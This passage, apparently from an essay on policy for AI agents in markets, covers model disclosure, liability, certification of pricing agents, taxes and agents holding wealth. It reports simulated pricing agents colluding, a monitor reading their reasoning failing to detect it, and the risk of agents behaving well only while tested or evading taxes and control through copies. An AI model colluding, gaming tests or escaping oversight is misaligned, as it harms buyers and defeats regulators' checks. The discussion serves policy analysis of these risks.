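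Disclosing which model is acting would help restore the assumption that buyers know the quality of what they buy. In *Project Deal*, people with the weaker model apparently didn't notice their disadvantage, so their provider could at least tell them. Telling the other side is riskier, because a seller that knows which model a shopper uses also knows which tricks work on it. The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but knowing this doesn't tell people how good the system is.

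Shahidi and colleagues note that a 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software and its updates. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so it wouldn't compensate someone whose agent pays 79 for something it could have bought for 50.

Rules on identity are meant to stop a seller from using many false names. A platform can require traders to log in, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that a banned trader can open another account. Proof-of-personhood systems, such as one that scans people's irises, are meant to give each human a single verifiable identity. Ratings attached to that identity would be much harder to escape. But such systems need very wide adoption, and people might rent out their identities. The systems could also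 weaken buyers by revealing who they are. Disney bought the land for its Florida park anonymously because owners would have raised their prices if they had known who was buying, and a shopper's agent may have the same reason to conceal whom it represents.

### Certified pricing agents and antitrust law

Competition law forbids firms from agreeing on prices, whether people or AI agents make the agreement. Sharing confidential data through common software can also be illegal. High prices without an agreement are largely legal, even if they do as much harm. A California law, in force since January 2026, makes it easier to bring a price-fixing case without direct evidence of a conspiracy. The law still requires a conspiracy, so it doesn't ban independent agents from learning to keep prices high.

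In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues propose that pricing agents should have to pass a test of their behaviour before they are used, so that sellers keep competing on price. In their simulated market, a unit costs $1 to supply, competition would bring the price to about $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.93.

| What the researchers did | Average price |
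|---|---|
| Told agents to maximise profit | $1.67 |
| Also told them to avoid collusion | $1.90 |
| Had another AI agent impose fines | $1.64 |
| Adjusted the model's internal activity | $1.49 |

The instruction to avoid collusion raised prices but lowered profits, so buyers and sellers both lost, apparently because the agents priced badly instead of competing. Such instructions worked better with a newer model, GPT-5.4. Reading the agents' reasoning didn't help either, because the model that read it rated the likelihood of collusion at 32 to 34% however strongly the researchers had pushed the agents towards or away from high prices.

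Riemer and colleagues therefore want certification to depend on the prices and profits an agent produces against a wide range of opponents. The tests would have to be secret and change often, and a firm that altered the approved instructions would lose its certificate. The main danger is an agent that recognises the test and competes only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions only during inspections. Even an agent that doesn't do this might behave differently after certification if, for example, its firm changed the format of its sales history.

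Critics ask why machines should meet a stricter standard than managers, who may legally follow a competitor's prices. Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates this only because people do it badly. That is a good reason to treat capable agents differently, but a certificate covering all markets may be too ambitious. A regulator could begin with markets that have few sellers and very similar products, where high prices are easiest to maintain.

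### Taxes and public funds

Better agents and fairer rules help little if people have nothing to sell, so some income has to reach them in another way. The second welfare theorem relies on such transfers. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation cut the yearly income of a household without capital from 1.40 to 0.50, while capital earned an average of 1.84 per household. A 49% tax on capital income, shared equally, would pay every household 0.90 and bring the poorest back to 1.40. A public fund that owned 49% of all capital could pay the same dividend. Both calculations assume that owners keep investing as before.

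An independent income also restores some rough equality, because people who can live without a deal can refuse it. A public fund can provide such an income, as Alaska's does on a small scale. It has paid residents a yearly dividend from invested oil money since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half because of a budget shortfall, so recipients depend on politicians as well as on the fund's returns.

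Taxes require a state that can collect them from the strongest participants. Suppose an owner earns 100 and owes 49. If inspectors catch half of all evaders, evasion pays unless the penalty is at least 98. If the owner's agents hide income so well that inspectors catch only one evader in ten, the penalty must be at least 490, nearly five years' income. Governments could concentrate taxes on things that are hard to hide, such as land and data centres. A land tax also has the advantage that it can't reduce the amount of land. A tax on computing would discourage useful work, though it might also leave more energy for people.

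Companies can also play governments off against each other. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from important parts of it. A public fund may be easier to maintain than a tax if it acquires its shares before their owners become powerful enough to refuse. After that, the fund depends on courts that can enforce shareholders' rights against a company.

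### When agents have wealth of their own

Most of these remedies are designed for agents that act for people. Shahidi and colleagues explicitly exclude AI that surpasses people in everything, and Sharp and colleagues consider who gets to use agents rather than agents that keep what they earn. Some of the remedies hold up better than others if agents own property and pursue their own aims.

| Remedy | What it restores | If agents hold wealth for their own aims |
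|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed agents | Rough equality in bargaining | People bargain better but have no more to sell |
| Posted prices, auctions, matching | Rough equality in bargaining | Haggling matters less, but the richest bidder still wins |
| Loyalty duties | Concern for the principal | There is no principal to be loyal to |
| Disclosure and identity | Known quality | Still useful, especially against agents that copy themselves |
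| Certification and antitrust | Price competition | Work only if someone can fine or stop the agent |
| Taxes and public funds | People's purchasing power | Work only if the state can collect from the agents |

Taxation comes closest to solving the problem in the second case, but it also depends most on the strength of the state. A state can threaten human tax evaders with prison, but for an agent with copies in several countries, losing its assets may be the only serious threat. A court could seize a data centre as long as people controlled the building and its power supply.

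Governments could also prevent the second case by continuing to treat AI systems as property, although some authors think legal rights for AIs would make conflict less likely. But property law alone wouldn't be enough. If a company's directors approve whatever its agents propose, the agents control the spending even though people own every share. To keep the company in the first case, somebody must be able to understand and overrule what its agents do. Large shareholders can pay for independent experts and agents to check, but a pensioner with a few shares would need a public auditor, or a guaranteed agent good enough to read the accounts.
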